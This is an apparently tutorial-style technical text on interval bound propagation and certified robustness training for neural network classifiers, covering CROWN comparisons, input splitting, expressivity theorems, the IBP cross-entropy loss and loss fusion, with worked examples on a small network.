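CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than IBP's, but not always. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* tested both methods on four-layer networks trained with IBP. The table gives the share of test images that each method could not certify as correctly classified.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
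| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

The unit h2 shows how CROWN can give a looser bound than IBP. With α = 1, CROWN's lower line for h2 is x1 − x2, which falls to −0.5 on the input box, while IBP's lower bound is 0 because h2 is never negative. The full triangle relaxation requires h2 to be at least 0 and at least x1 − x2, so its bounds are never worse than IBP's if it starts from IBP's hidden intervals or tighter ones. A verifier that uses CROWN can compute both CROWN's and IBP's lower bounds and keep the larger.

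### Splitting the input

Splitting the input box into pieces and bounding each piece separately can also tighten IBP's bounds. Every input in the perturbation set lies in at least one piece, so the smallest of the pieces' bounds is a sound bound for the whole set.

In the small network, splitting the range of x1 into the halves [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], with x2 still in [0, 1], gives a lower bound of 0 on d_2. In the first half, h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 is at most 1, so d_2 ≥ 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. In the second half, h1 is at least 1 and h2 is at most 1.5, so d_2 ≥ 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Splitting the range into quarters raises the bound to 0.25, because the two values that IBP uses for x1 then differ by at most 0.25.

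| Number of pieces along x1 | Bound on d_2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| k | 0.5 − 1/k |

The bound on d_1 is 0.5 for any number of pieces, so four pieces are enough for IBP to prove that the network is robust.

The choice of coordinate matters, because cutting x2 instead leaves the bound on d_2 at −0.5 however many pieces one uses. In the piece next to x2 = 0, x1 can still be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so IBP combines h1 = 0.5 with h2 = 1.5.

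Splitting reduces the absolute error but may not reduce the relative error. For small balls around (1, 0.5), τ is 0.5 no matter how small ε is, but the IBP interval and the true range both shrink, and so does the difference between their widths. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) calls this difference the excess width and derives an upper limit on it for general networks. For a fixed network, only a narrower input interval lowers that limit. Linear relaxations can do better because they are exact on any piece with no unstable ReLU. In the half with x1 in [1, 1.5], x1 − x2 is never negative, so CROWN returns the exact minimum of d_2 there, 0.5, while IBP returns 0.

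ReluVal, a verifier described in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), keeps dependencies by propagating linear formulas in the inputs, which it replaces with plain intervals where a ReLU is unstable. If the resulting bounds do not prove the property, it tests a few sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the input box and repeats the process on the pieces, up to a preset limit.

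The number of pieces limits this approach. The aircraft collision avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs, and cutting each input's interval into quarters gives 1,024 pieces. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even cutting each pixel's interval in two gives 2^784 pieces. A verifier can choose which coordinates to cut, but *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that splitting still becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Complete verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on unstable ReLUs and bound each case with a linear relaxation.

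## Which functions interval bounds can certify

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how loose their IBP bounds are. The earlier pair of layers, for example, returned its input unchanged but doubled the radius of the box. A loose bound on one network therefore does not rule out a tight bound on another network for the same task.

### One function, two networks

Two ways to clip a number x to the range from 0 to 1 are

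c1(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

c2(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

The formulas c1(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and c2(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) agree for every x, and on [0, 2] their true range is [0, 1]. For c1, IBP returns [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. For c2, the inner ReLU gives [0, 2], subtracting it from 1 gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1]. Subtracting that from 1 gives [0, 1], which is the exact range. On [10, 11], where both formulas always equal 1, IBP still returns [0, 2] for c1 but the single value 1 for c2.

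Interval bounds on c1 are loose because one of its terms increases with x while the other decreases. Extra ReLUs alone don't loosen the bounds. For example, the formula x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has exact bounds on every interval because ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) are both nondecreasing in x.

An extra ReLU can make the small network certifiable. On the input box x2 is never negative, so x1 + x2 is at least x1 − x2 and h1 is at least h2. This means h1 − h2 equals g = ReLU(h1 − h2), and d_2 = h1 − h2 + 0.5 equals g + 0.5. The new network has a second hidden layer that computes g and passes on h1 and h2, and its last logit is f2 = 2·h1 − g − 0.5. All logits stay the same on the box. IBP gives [−1, 2.5] for h1 − h2 and [0, 2.5] for g, so the lower bound on d_2 rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the exact minimum. The lower bound on d_1 is still 0.5, so IBP certifies the new network.

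Choosing this layer required knowing in advance that h1 − h2 is never negative, which is what IBP had failed to prove.

### The positive theorem

The classical universal approximation theorem states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as one likes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a version that includes the interval bounds. For every such function f and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the domain,

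[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP output of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. If l + δ exceeds u − δ, the left-hand interval is empty. When B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical theorem. It also covers functions with several outputs, such as a vector of logit differences.

If f consists of the logit differences of a trained network, the theorem provides a second network with almost the same differences, and IBP certifies this second network wherever the exact minima of the first exceed δ. Accuracy and interval certificates are therefore compatible in principle.

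The proof builds the network explicitly. It cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice has its own function, which is 0 where f lies below the slice, δ/2 where f lies above it, and rises with f in between. Together these functions add up to f minus its minimum. For each slice, Baader and colleagues construct a small network with outputs between 0 and 1:

1. Lay a grid over the domain, so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
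2. Wherever f lies above the slice on a whole box of the grid, add a "bump", a function that is 1 on that box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
3. Sum the bumps and clip the sum s at 1 with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

The clipping stops errors from adding up where bumps overlap. If f is well above the slice on B, at least one bump is exactly 1 on all of B and the others are at least 0, so the clipped sum is exactly 1. If f is well below the slice, every bump is exactly 0. Slices between l and u actually take values from 0 to 1 on B. Only two slices near l and two near u can cause an error, and each contributes at most δ/2.

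Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], using five slices and δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], f ranges from −2 to 2, while IBP on the network returns [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below the maximum of f but is still valid for the network, which only approximates f.

### Size, other activations and hardness

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to "squashable" activations. These include every non-decreasing function with finite limits at both ends, such as sigmoid and tanh, and every activation that can be used to build such a function. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input of any such function by a large enough factor brings the function close to a step from 0 to 1, and the difference of two steps is a bump. A sigmoid never reaches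 its limits, so this proof uses thinner slices, of height δ/3.

For m inputs, Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs per bump in the original construction and 4m + 2 in their own, or 7,837 and 3,138 for an MNIST image. These sizes would be manageable if a few bumps were enough, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per axis, ten inputs give 10^10 cells. They describe both constructions as exponential.

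They also proved that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, finding both ends of the output range to within δ is NP-hard for every δ < 1/2. For δ ≥ 1/2 it is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both ends is always close enough. Like the proof by Katz and colleagues, theirs encodes a logical formula in a network. The network's maximum is near 1 if the formula can be made true and near 0 otherwise, so estimating it with any error below 1/2 distinguishes the two cases.

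A polynomial-time procedure for converting any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds would solve this problem, because a single IBP pass through the new network would give the range. So no such procedure exists unless P = NP, even though adding a ReLU was enough for the small network. This too is a worst-case result, so compact certifiable networks may still exist for particular tasks, and training may find them.

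### Three points that no network can fully certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an apparently opposite result. It considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class, and a network with one output whose sign is the prediction. The intervals of radius ε around these points do not touch when ε < 1. Yet no single feed-forward ReLU network of any size lets IBP prove the correct sign on all three intervals for every ε < 1.

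Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, the smallest box containing both inputs has a box strictly inside it whose IBP output contains that value. In this case, there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose IBP output contains 0. Choose ε < 1 so that [−ε, ε] contains [a, b]. Enlarging a box never removes values from its IBP output, so the IBP output for [−ε, ε] also contains 0, and IBP cannot prove that the network is positive there.

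A family of networks with two ReLUs shows what goes wrong. For 0 ≤ a < 1 and k = 1/(1 − a), let

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − a) − k·ReLU(−x − a).

This function is 1 between −a and a, falls to 0 at −1 and 1, and is negative outside [−1, 1]. It classifies all three intervals correctly for every ε < 1. Around −2 and 2, only one ReLU is positive, so the IBP bounds are exact. Around 0, the IBP lower bound combines the maximum values of both ReLUs, although one reaches its maximum at x = ε and the other at x = −ε. For ε > a, the lower bound is therefore 1 − 2k(ε − a), which is positive only if ε < (1 + a)/2.

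| a | Slope k | IBP certifies all three points for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ε < 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | ε < 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | ε < 0.99 |

For every ε below 1, there is a network that interval bounds can certify, but certification of that same network fails at some larger ε still below 1. The two theorems are compatible because the network is chosen after δ in the positive theorem, and so may depend on it, but before ε in the three-point theorem. As ε approaches 1, the smallest value of f on [−ε, ε] shrinks towards 0 and eventually drops below any δ fixed in advance.

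Wang and colleagues have a positive result for the case where ε is fixed beforehand, as it is in robustness benchmarks. Suppose a continuous function gives the same class throughout the ε-ball around each of finitely many points, and its value is never on the decision boundary in those balls. Then there is a network that agrees with the function at all the points and that IBP certifies at each of them. Because the balls are closed and bounded, the function's values keep a minimum positive distance from the boundary, and any δ below that distance suffices.

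Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the weak results of certified training. They cite certified accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary accuracy above 95%. The three-point theorem alone can't explain this gap. The experiments used a fixed ε, and if a robust classifier with some margin exists for that ε, so does a network that IBP can certify.

The limit also depends on real numbers having no largest value below 1, whereas floating-point numbers do have one. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes exactly the same predictions and that interval bounds can prove robust. The theorem needs no tolerance. The interval bounds can match any rounded target function exactly, even when the activation is the identity,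 because rounding makes the network non-linear.

### Why depth matters

Mirman and colleagues' other theorem holds even for a fixed radius. It concerns k points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1 and 1. For any radius α between 0 and 1, if k is at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5, no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide, can output exactly these labels at the points and also have IBP prove the correct sign within α of each. The threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust on such points exist for every α below 1, but IBP cannot prove that they are robust.

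The reason is the same one that made c1 loose on [10, 11]. Each change of label needs ReLUs that bend the function, and these stay active far beyond the bend. Their slopes cancel in the true function, but IBP adds their absolute values. After enough changes of label, the sum at one end of the row is so large that the interval around an output of 1 or −1 includes 0. The networks in the positive theorem avoid this because their extra layers clip the intermediate sums before the errors accumulate.

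### Exact bounds and tighter relaxations

The positive theorem allows a small error δ. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* instead studies which functions can be computed by a network whose bounds are exact on every box. These functions are continuous and piecewise linear, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

With a single input, IBP can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, because we can build any such function from scaled and shifted copies of c2. It cannot be exact for |x|. Since |x| is 1 at both −1 and 1, any network that computes it has some interval strictly between those points for which IBP's output contains 1, even though |x| is less than 1 there. The table shows that tighter relaxations do better for functions of one input. "Open" means the paper leaves the question unanswered.

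| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN with the same kind of lower line for every ReLU | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The triangle relaxation also allows a wider choice of networks. A convex function with n linear pieces can be written as a linear term plus n − 1 ReLUs, each opening to the left or right. The triangle bounds are exact for all 2^(n − 1) combinations of directions. If CROWN always uses the lower line h ≥ 0, its bounds are exact for only one network of a similar form.

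With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation is inexact for a function as simple as max(x, y). Written as y + ReLU(x − y), the function has a triangle upper bound of 1.5 on the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], while its true maximum is 1. No other finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The paper shows that, close to a suitable point where x = y, any such network can be replaced with this formula without loosening the bounds. Since the formula's bounds are inexact there, the original network's must be too. This is surprising because the simple interval rule for max pooling gives the exact range of max(x, y) on any box.

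The same argument shows that interval bounds cannot be exact on every box for d_2, which equals x2 + min(x1, x2) + 0.5 on the small network's input box. The extra ReLU made the lower bound exact only on that box.

Multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) constructs networks for which a relaxation applied layer by layer gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum, for any chosen T. The early layers map the inputs to a set that is not convex. The relaxation fills in the missing points, where the later layers have much smaller outputs. The existence of a gap matters more than its size, since multiplying the last layer by a constant multiplies the gap too.

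### From existence to training

Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find a network that is both accurate and certifiable, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. This conclusion assumes that some function with the desired accuracy and robustness exists and is known. In practice, training starts from a finite set of labelled images, and a classifier that is robust on all of them may still do badly on new ones. The theorems also give no useful limit on the network size needed for real images. The networks constructed in the proofs store the target function piece by piece on a grid, and the proofs give no reason to expect gradient descent to find anything similar.

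Expressivity alone would favour training with tighter relaxations, because any network with exact IBP bounds also has exact triangle bounds, but the reverse is not true. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* suggests that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if training could solve the harder optimisation problems they create. So far, tighter relaxations have not produced better results, and the leading training methods that the paper lists in 2023 all build on IBP.

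## The IBP loss: cross-entropy on the lower bounds

Gradient descent needs a single number that measures how badly the network does on an image, but IBP returns K − 1 lower bounds. The IBP loss combines these bounds by using them in place of the logit differences in the cross-entropy formula. No input in the perturbation set can cause a loss larger than the IBP loss. For the small network, the IBP loss is 1.180, while the largest loss that any input in the box causes is 0.680.

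### From bounds on differences to a bound on the loss

Standard training minimises the loss at the training images themselves. Robust training aims to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

max over x' of log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d_i(x'))).

Finding this maximum exactly takes too long to do at every training step, so training methods approximate it. The IBP loss approximates it from above, in three steps:

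1. Subtracting f_y from every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and turns the logits into 0 for the true class and −d_i for each wrong class.
2. Each term exp(−d_i) falls as d_i rises, so replacing d_i with a smaller number never lowers the loss.
3. Because IBP is sound, d^IBP_i is at most d_i(x') for every x' in the perturbation set.

Hence, for every such x',

log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d_i(x'))) ≤ log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d^IBP_i)).

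The right-hand side is the IBP loss. It does not depend on x', so it also bounds the maximum.

An attack gives a bound from the other side, because the loss at any particular input is at most the maximum:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

The worst-case loss can never exceed the IBP loss, so training that lowers the IBP loss also lowers the limit on the worst-case loss. Lowering the adversarial loss doesn't guarantee this, because the loss may stay high at inputs that the attack misses.

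The derivation works for any sound lower bounds. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, for example, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained networks on bounds from a linear relaxation, with a separate minimisation for each wrong class. The derivation also works for other loss functions that have two properties stated by De Palma and colleagues: the loss must not change when all logits shift equally, and it must rise with every logit except that of the true class. The squared error between the logits and a fixed target lacks the first property.

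A program needs no new loss function. It can pass the negated bounds to an ordinary cross-entropy routine as if they were logits:

```
logits = −d_IBP          (entry y is 0)
loss = cross_entropy(logits, y)
```

Using a standard cross-entropy routine is also safer than computing the exponentials directly, because the routine subtracts the largest logit first, which prevents overflow without changing the loss. With a bound of −100, for example, the direct computation needs exp(100), which is too large for single precision. Bounds this low can easily occur before training has tightened them.

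### Why the IBP loss can be too high

Loose bounds are the obvious cause, since d^IBP_i may lie well below the exact minimum d*_i. But the loss can be too high even when every bound is exact. The formula uses the minimum of every logit difference at once, although different classes may reach their minima at different inputs. Evaluating the loss at the exact minima separates the two effects:

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d*_i)) ≤ IBP loss.

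The right-hand gap comes from loose bounds, and the left-hand gap from combining different inputs.

A linear classifier with one input t in [−1, 1] shows the left-hand gap alone. Let its logits be f0 = 1, f1 = −t and f2 = t, with true class 0. Then

d_1 = 1 + t and d_2 = 1 − t.

IBP finds the minimum of both differences, which is 0, but d_1 reaches it at t = −1 and d_2 at t = 1. At either end, one difference is 0 and the other is 2, so the loss is log(1 + 1 + exp(−2)) = 0.759. This is the worst-case loss, because the loss is lower everywhere in between. The IBP loss sets both differences to 0 and gives log 3 = 1.099. A tighter verifier would not lower the IBP loss, because the bounds are already exact.

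De Palma and colleagues equate the worst-case loss with the loss at the exact minima. This equality holds only if a single input minimises every logit difference. With two classes there is only one difference, so the condition always holds. With more classes the equality can fail, as in the example, but their conclusion that the verifier's loss is an upper bound is still correct.

When there are at least three classes, the gap from combining inputs is always less than log(K − 1), which is 0.69 for three classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. Let a be the largest of the numbers exp(−d*_i). Some input attains the corresponding minimum, so the worst-case loss is at least log(1 + a). The loss at the exact minima is at most log(1 + (K − 1)a), since each of its K − 1 exponential terms is at most a. These two logarithms differ by less than log(K − 1). The gap from loose bounds has no such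 limit, since the IBP loss is at least 1,000 if the lowest IBP bound is −1,000.

The loss can penalize a combination of low logit differences that no single input produces. This matters for training but not for certification, which only requires each difference to stay positive on its own.

### The small network's losses

The table shows the cross-entropy of the small network at x = (1, 0.5), followed by the loss for three sets of lower bounds with ε = 0.5.

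| Values used | d_1 | d_2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit differences at x | 2 | 1.5 | 0.306 |
| Exact minima | 1 | 0.5 | 0.680 |
| IBP bounds, merged last layer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.180 |
| IBP bounds, separate logit bounds | −1.5 | −2.5 | 2.872 |

The input (0.5, 0) minimises both differences, so 0.680 is the true worst-case loss. The remaining 0.500 in the IBP loss comes entirely from loose bounds. Merging the last layer removes 1.691 from the loss, more than three times the remaining error.

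The IBP bounds also combine different points, because they use different corners of the hidden box for d_1 and d_2. The largest loss at any single point of the hidden box is 1.024, at the corner (0.5, 1.5). Training could use this maximum instead, and the bound would still be sound. The loss is a convex function of the hidden values, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner, but a layer of 512 units has 2^512 corners, too many to check. The signs of the weights determine the worst corner for one difference, but not for a sum of exponentials in which the worst corner differs between classes.

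### What a loss below log 2 certifies

If the IBP loss is below log 2, or about 0.693, the network is robust at x. The sum of the terms exp(−d^IBP_i) must then be less than 1, so each term is less than 1 and each bound is positive.

The converse is false. If all K − 1 bounds are positive, each term is less than 1, but their sum can approach K − 1 and the loss can approach log K. With ten classes and every bound equal to 1, IBP certifies the network even though the loss is 1.46. If the bounds are equal, each must exceed log 9 = 2.20 for the loss to fall below log 2, or log 999 = 6.91 with a thousand classes.

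There are therefore three cases:

- A loss below log 2 means that every bound is positive.
- A loss of log K or more means that at least one bound is zero or negative.
- For a loss in between, one has to look at the bounds themselves.

The small network has three classes, and its IBP loss of 1.180 exceeds log 3 = 1.099, so at least one bound is not positive. With two classes, log K equals log 2, so the loss alone determines whether the bound is positive.

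The average IBP loss over a dataset limits how many images IBP can fail to certify. Each uncertified image has a loss of at least log 2, so the share of these images is at most the average loss divided by log 2. If the average is 0.1, for example, IBP certifies at least 85.5% of the images. Counting the images whose lower bounds are all positive gives a more accurate figure, because a few very high losses can dominate the average.

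### Worst-case logits and the mixed objective

Gowal and colleagues introduce the loss using what they call worst-case logits. They set the true class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound, then compute the ordinary cross-entropy of these logits. In the small network, the logit intervals [1, 5], [−1, 2.5] and [0, 3.5] give the worst-case logits (1, 2.5, 3.5) and a loss of 2.872.

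With the merged last layer, the corresponding vector is (0, −0.5, 0.5), which contains a 0 for the true class and the negated IBP bounds for the others. Its loss is 1.180. The name can be misleading because there may be no input that produces these logits, even if we add a constant to all of them, and in the small network there is none.

Their training objective mixes the loss at the original image, which they call the nominal or clean case, with the IBP loss:

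κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. If ε is 0, the box is a single point, both losses are equal and κ has no effect. During training, κ falls from 1 while ε rises from 0. Gowal and colleagues found that a final κ of 1/2 worked well on all four of their datasets.

The perturbation set includes x itself, so the IBP loss already bounds the clean loss, and a bound on the worst-case loss does not need the clean term. Gowal and colleagues include the term to increase accuracy on unaltered images. The small network shows how the IBP loss alone can reduce accuracy.

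Suppose training can only multiply the last layer's weights and biases by a positive number c. This changes neither the predictions nor the signs of the bounds. But the IBP bounds become 0.5c and −0.5c, so the IBP loss is

log(1 + exp(−c/2) + exp(c/2)).

The IBP loss falls as c shrinks towards 0, where all logits are equal and the loss is log 3. At c = 1, its derivative is 0.16, so gradient descent on the IBP loss would shrink the last layer. The derivative of the clean loss there is −0.45. With κ = 1/2, the two derivatives average to −0.14, so gradient descent would enlarge the last layer.

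The same thing can happen in any network whose IBP loss exceeds log K, because a network that ignores its input and returns equal logits has an IBP loss of exactly log K. The clean term penalises this solution.

The mixed objective no longer bounds the worst-case loss. If the IBP bounds of the small network were exact, the mixed value for κ = 1/2 would be (0.306 + 0.680)/2 = 0.493, below the worst-case loss of 0.680. The mixed objective still gives a weaker guarantee: the clean loss is never negative, so the IBP loss is at most the mixed value divided by 1 − κ. With κ = 1/2, a mixed value below 0.347 proves robustness. The trained network's certificates do not depend on κ, because a verifier computes them directly from the bounds.

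### The gradient

To see how the IBP loss changes the weights, start with its derivative with respect to each bound. Let

p_i = exp(−d^IBP_i) / (1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−d^IBP_j))

be the softmax share of wrong class i, computed from the bounds. Then

∂(IBP loss)/∂d^IBP_i = −p_i.

Raising the bound for class i by a small amount lowers the loss by p_i times that amount. In the small network, p_1 = 0.19 and p_2 = 0.51, so the loss is most sensitive to the bound for class 2, the class that IBP has not ruled out. At x itself, these values are only 0.10 and 0.16. The IBP loss therefore gives a strong gradient on an image that the network already classifies correctly.

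The gradient then passes to the centre μ and the radius r of the last hidden box. With the merged weights W̃, the bounds are W̃μ + b̃ − |W̃|r, so for hidden unit j

∂(IBP loss)/∂μ_j = −Σ over i ≠ y of p_i·W̃_ij

∂(IBP loss)/∂r_j = Σ over i ≠ y of p_i·|W̃_ij|.

Different classes' contributions to the derivative of the loss can cancel for an interval's centre but are never negative for its radius, so widening an interval around a fixed centre never lowers the loss. In the small network, the derivative is −0.69 with respect to the centre of h1, 0.32 with respect to the centre of h2, and 0.69 with respect to each radius.

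Earlier layers also compute their radii with absolute weights, so every weight affects the loss through the centres, which use W, and through the radii, which use |W|. Training therefore moves the centres, as usual, and also shortens the intervals. Shortening the intervals tends to weaken paths that cancel in the true function but not in the IBP interval, such as the two paths from x1 to d_2 through h1 and h2. The derivative of the IBP loss with respect to the weight on x1 in h2 is 0.76, compared with 0.06 for the clean loss. A gradient step lowers this weight and so weakens the path through h2.

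A ReLU blocks the gradient through any negative pre-activation bound. The pre-activation of h2 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], and the ReLU raises the lower bound to 0. A small change in the pre-activation's lower bound therefore doesn't affect the loss, and only the upper bound passes on a gradient. If both bounds are negative, the ReLU is inactive on the whole box and neither bound passes on a gradient.

The effect on |W| is easiest to see without hidden layers. For a linear classifier with weight rows w_i and the full ℓ∞ ball, the IBP loss is

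log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d_i(x) + ε‖w_y − w_i‖_1)),

where ‖·‖_1 is the sum of absolute values. Each logit difference loses ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. Wong and Kolter describe robustness for linear models in the same terms, as an ℓ1 penalty inside the loss. Ordinary ℓ1 regularisation adds the penalty outside the loss and presses on the weights equally hard whatever the predictions. Inside the loss, the pressure is proportional to p_i, so it nearly disappears for images with large positive bounds.

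An ℓ1 penalty tends to push many weights to or near zero, and Gowal and colleagues observed sparse weights in practice. When they trained a small MNIST network with IBP for ε = 0.1, its first-layer filters were mostly close to zero, unlike those of a network with standard training. Sparsity is not specific to IBP, however. The method of Wong and colleagues gave even sparser filters on MNIST, and training on PGD examples also gave sparser filters than standard training on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues take this sparsity as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, so they often prefer larger networks.

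### Comparison with hinge and softplus losses

Earlier methods applied a separate loss to the bound for each wrong class and combined the results. Two common choices, added over the classes, are

hinge: Σ over i ≠ y of max(0, m − d^IBP_i), for a chosen margin m

softplus: Σ over i ≠ y of log(1 + exp(−d^IBP_i)).

The hinge loss gives every class below the margin the same weight and ignores the others, while softplus changes the weight smoothly. With two classes, the softplus sum equals the cross-entropy on the lower bounds, and with more classes it is at least as large. If a_i is exp(−d^IBP_i), the cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ a_i). The softplus sum is the logarithm of the product of all the factors 1 + a_i, which expands to 1 + Σ a_i plus nonnegative terms. The softplus sum is therefore also a sound bound on the worst-case cross-entropy, but a looser one. For the small network it is 1.448,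 compared with 1.180 for the cross-entropy on the lower bounds.

The losses also distribute the gradient differently. Softplus weights class i by a_i/(1 + a_i), regardless of the other classes, which gives 0.38 and 0.62 in the small network. If the bounds were −10 and −12, as they might be early in training, softplus would give both classes a weight of almost 1, while cross-entropy would give them 0.12 and 0.88. The cross-entropy weights always add up to less than 1, even with a thousand classes.

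Gowal and colleagues also compared softplus with cross-entropy in their MNIST experiment on the merged last layer. The table gives the median IBP-verified errors.

| Network | Merged last layer in training | Softplus | Cross-entropy | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 30.09% | 25.67% | 4.42 |
| Small | Yes | 26.21% | 24.94% | 1.27 |
| Medium | No | 20.24% | 18.10% | 2.14 |
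| Medium | Yes | 19.96% | 18.02% | 1.94 |
| Large | No | 18.32% | 16.39% | 1.93 |
| Large | Yes | 18.03% | 16.33% | 1.70 |

Cross-entropy does better in every row. The interquartile ranges overlap only for the small network with the merged layer, so the other five differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In the small network, using either cross-entropy or the merged layer alone gives most of the improvement from using both. In the larger networks, cross-entropy still lowers the error by about two points.

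The experiment does not show why cross-entropy does better than softplus. Softplus weights the classes more evenly, so it may put too much weight on classes that are unlikely to overtake the true one. But the softplus sum also puts more total weight on the bounds, and Gowal and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They report that cross-entropy also beats hinge losses and that its advantage holds on their other datasets, but their detailed comparison covers only softplus on MNIST.

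### Loss fusion

Unlike IBP, methods such as CROWN-IBP carry a separate set of coefficients for each class through their backward pass, so their computation grows with K. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, avoid this by treating the loss itself as the network's output. They call the technique loss fusion. It bounds the sum

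S = 1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−d_i)

from above, and the logarithm of that bound is a bound on the loss. S is a single number, so one set of coefficients is enough.

The method works as follows:

1. Use IBP to find an interval for every hidden unit and every logit difference.
2. Replace each exp(−d_i) with the straight line through its values at the two ends of the interval for d_i. The exponential function is convex, so the line lies on or above it.
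3. Add up the lines. The result is one linear function of the logit differences.
4. Work backwards to the inputs as in CROWN, then maximise over the input box and take the logarithm.

For the small network, the IBP intervals are [0.5, 4] for d_1 and [−0.5, 3] for d_2. The two lines give

S ≤ 3.111 − 0.168·d_1 − 0.457·d_2 = 2.882 − 0.625·h1 + 0.289·h2.

Substituting h1 = x1 + x2 and the upper line h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.375 gives

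S ≤ 2.991 − 0.408·x1 − 0.841·x2.

The right-hand side is largest at (0.5, 0), where it equals 2.787, so the loss is at most log 2.787 = 1.025. The IBP loss corresponds to a cruder version of step 2 that bounds each exponential above by a horizontal line at its largest value. This line doesn't depend on d_i, so the backward pass has no terms in d_i to propagate.

Xu and colleagues prove that fusion gives a bound at least as tight as the usual approach if both start from the same intervals for the logit differences. In practice they often do not. CROWN-IBP computes tighter lower bounds for the differences, one class at a time, and puts those into the loss. Fusion saves that work by taking the intervals from IBP. The small network shows the effect:

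| Bound on the loss | Intervals for d_1 and d_2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IBP loss | IBP | 1.180 |
| Loss fusion | IBP | 1.025 |
| Loss at the separate lower bounds | CROWN | 0.764 |
| Loss fusion | CROWN | 0.747 |
| Exact worst-case loss | – | 0.680 |

With the same intervals, fusion gives the tighter bound in both cases. But the version that takes less compute gives a bound of 1.025, which is looser than the 0.764 from bounding each class separately.

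A fused bound below log 2 would prove robustness, just as an IBP loss below log 2 would. None of the fused bounds for the small network is that low, even though CROWN's separate bounds of 1 and 0.25 prove the network is robust. Fusion is therefore more useful for training than for certifying a finished network.

The savings in training are large. Xu and colleagues measured the time per epoch on four 11 GB graphics cards. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and ResNeXt is a deep network with many parallel branches.

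| Network and dataset | Standard training | IBP | Linear bounds for each class | Linear bounds with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 11.9 s | 22.2 s | 56.1 s | 33.4 s |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 14.8 s | 32.4 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| Seven-layer network, Tiny ImageNet | 56.7 s | 112.1 s | out of memory | 163.3 s |

For the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, fusion also cuts memory use from 20.5 to 10.3 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, training runs at the chosen batch size only with fusion.

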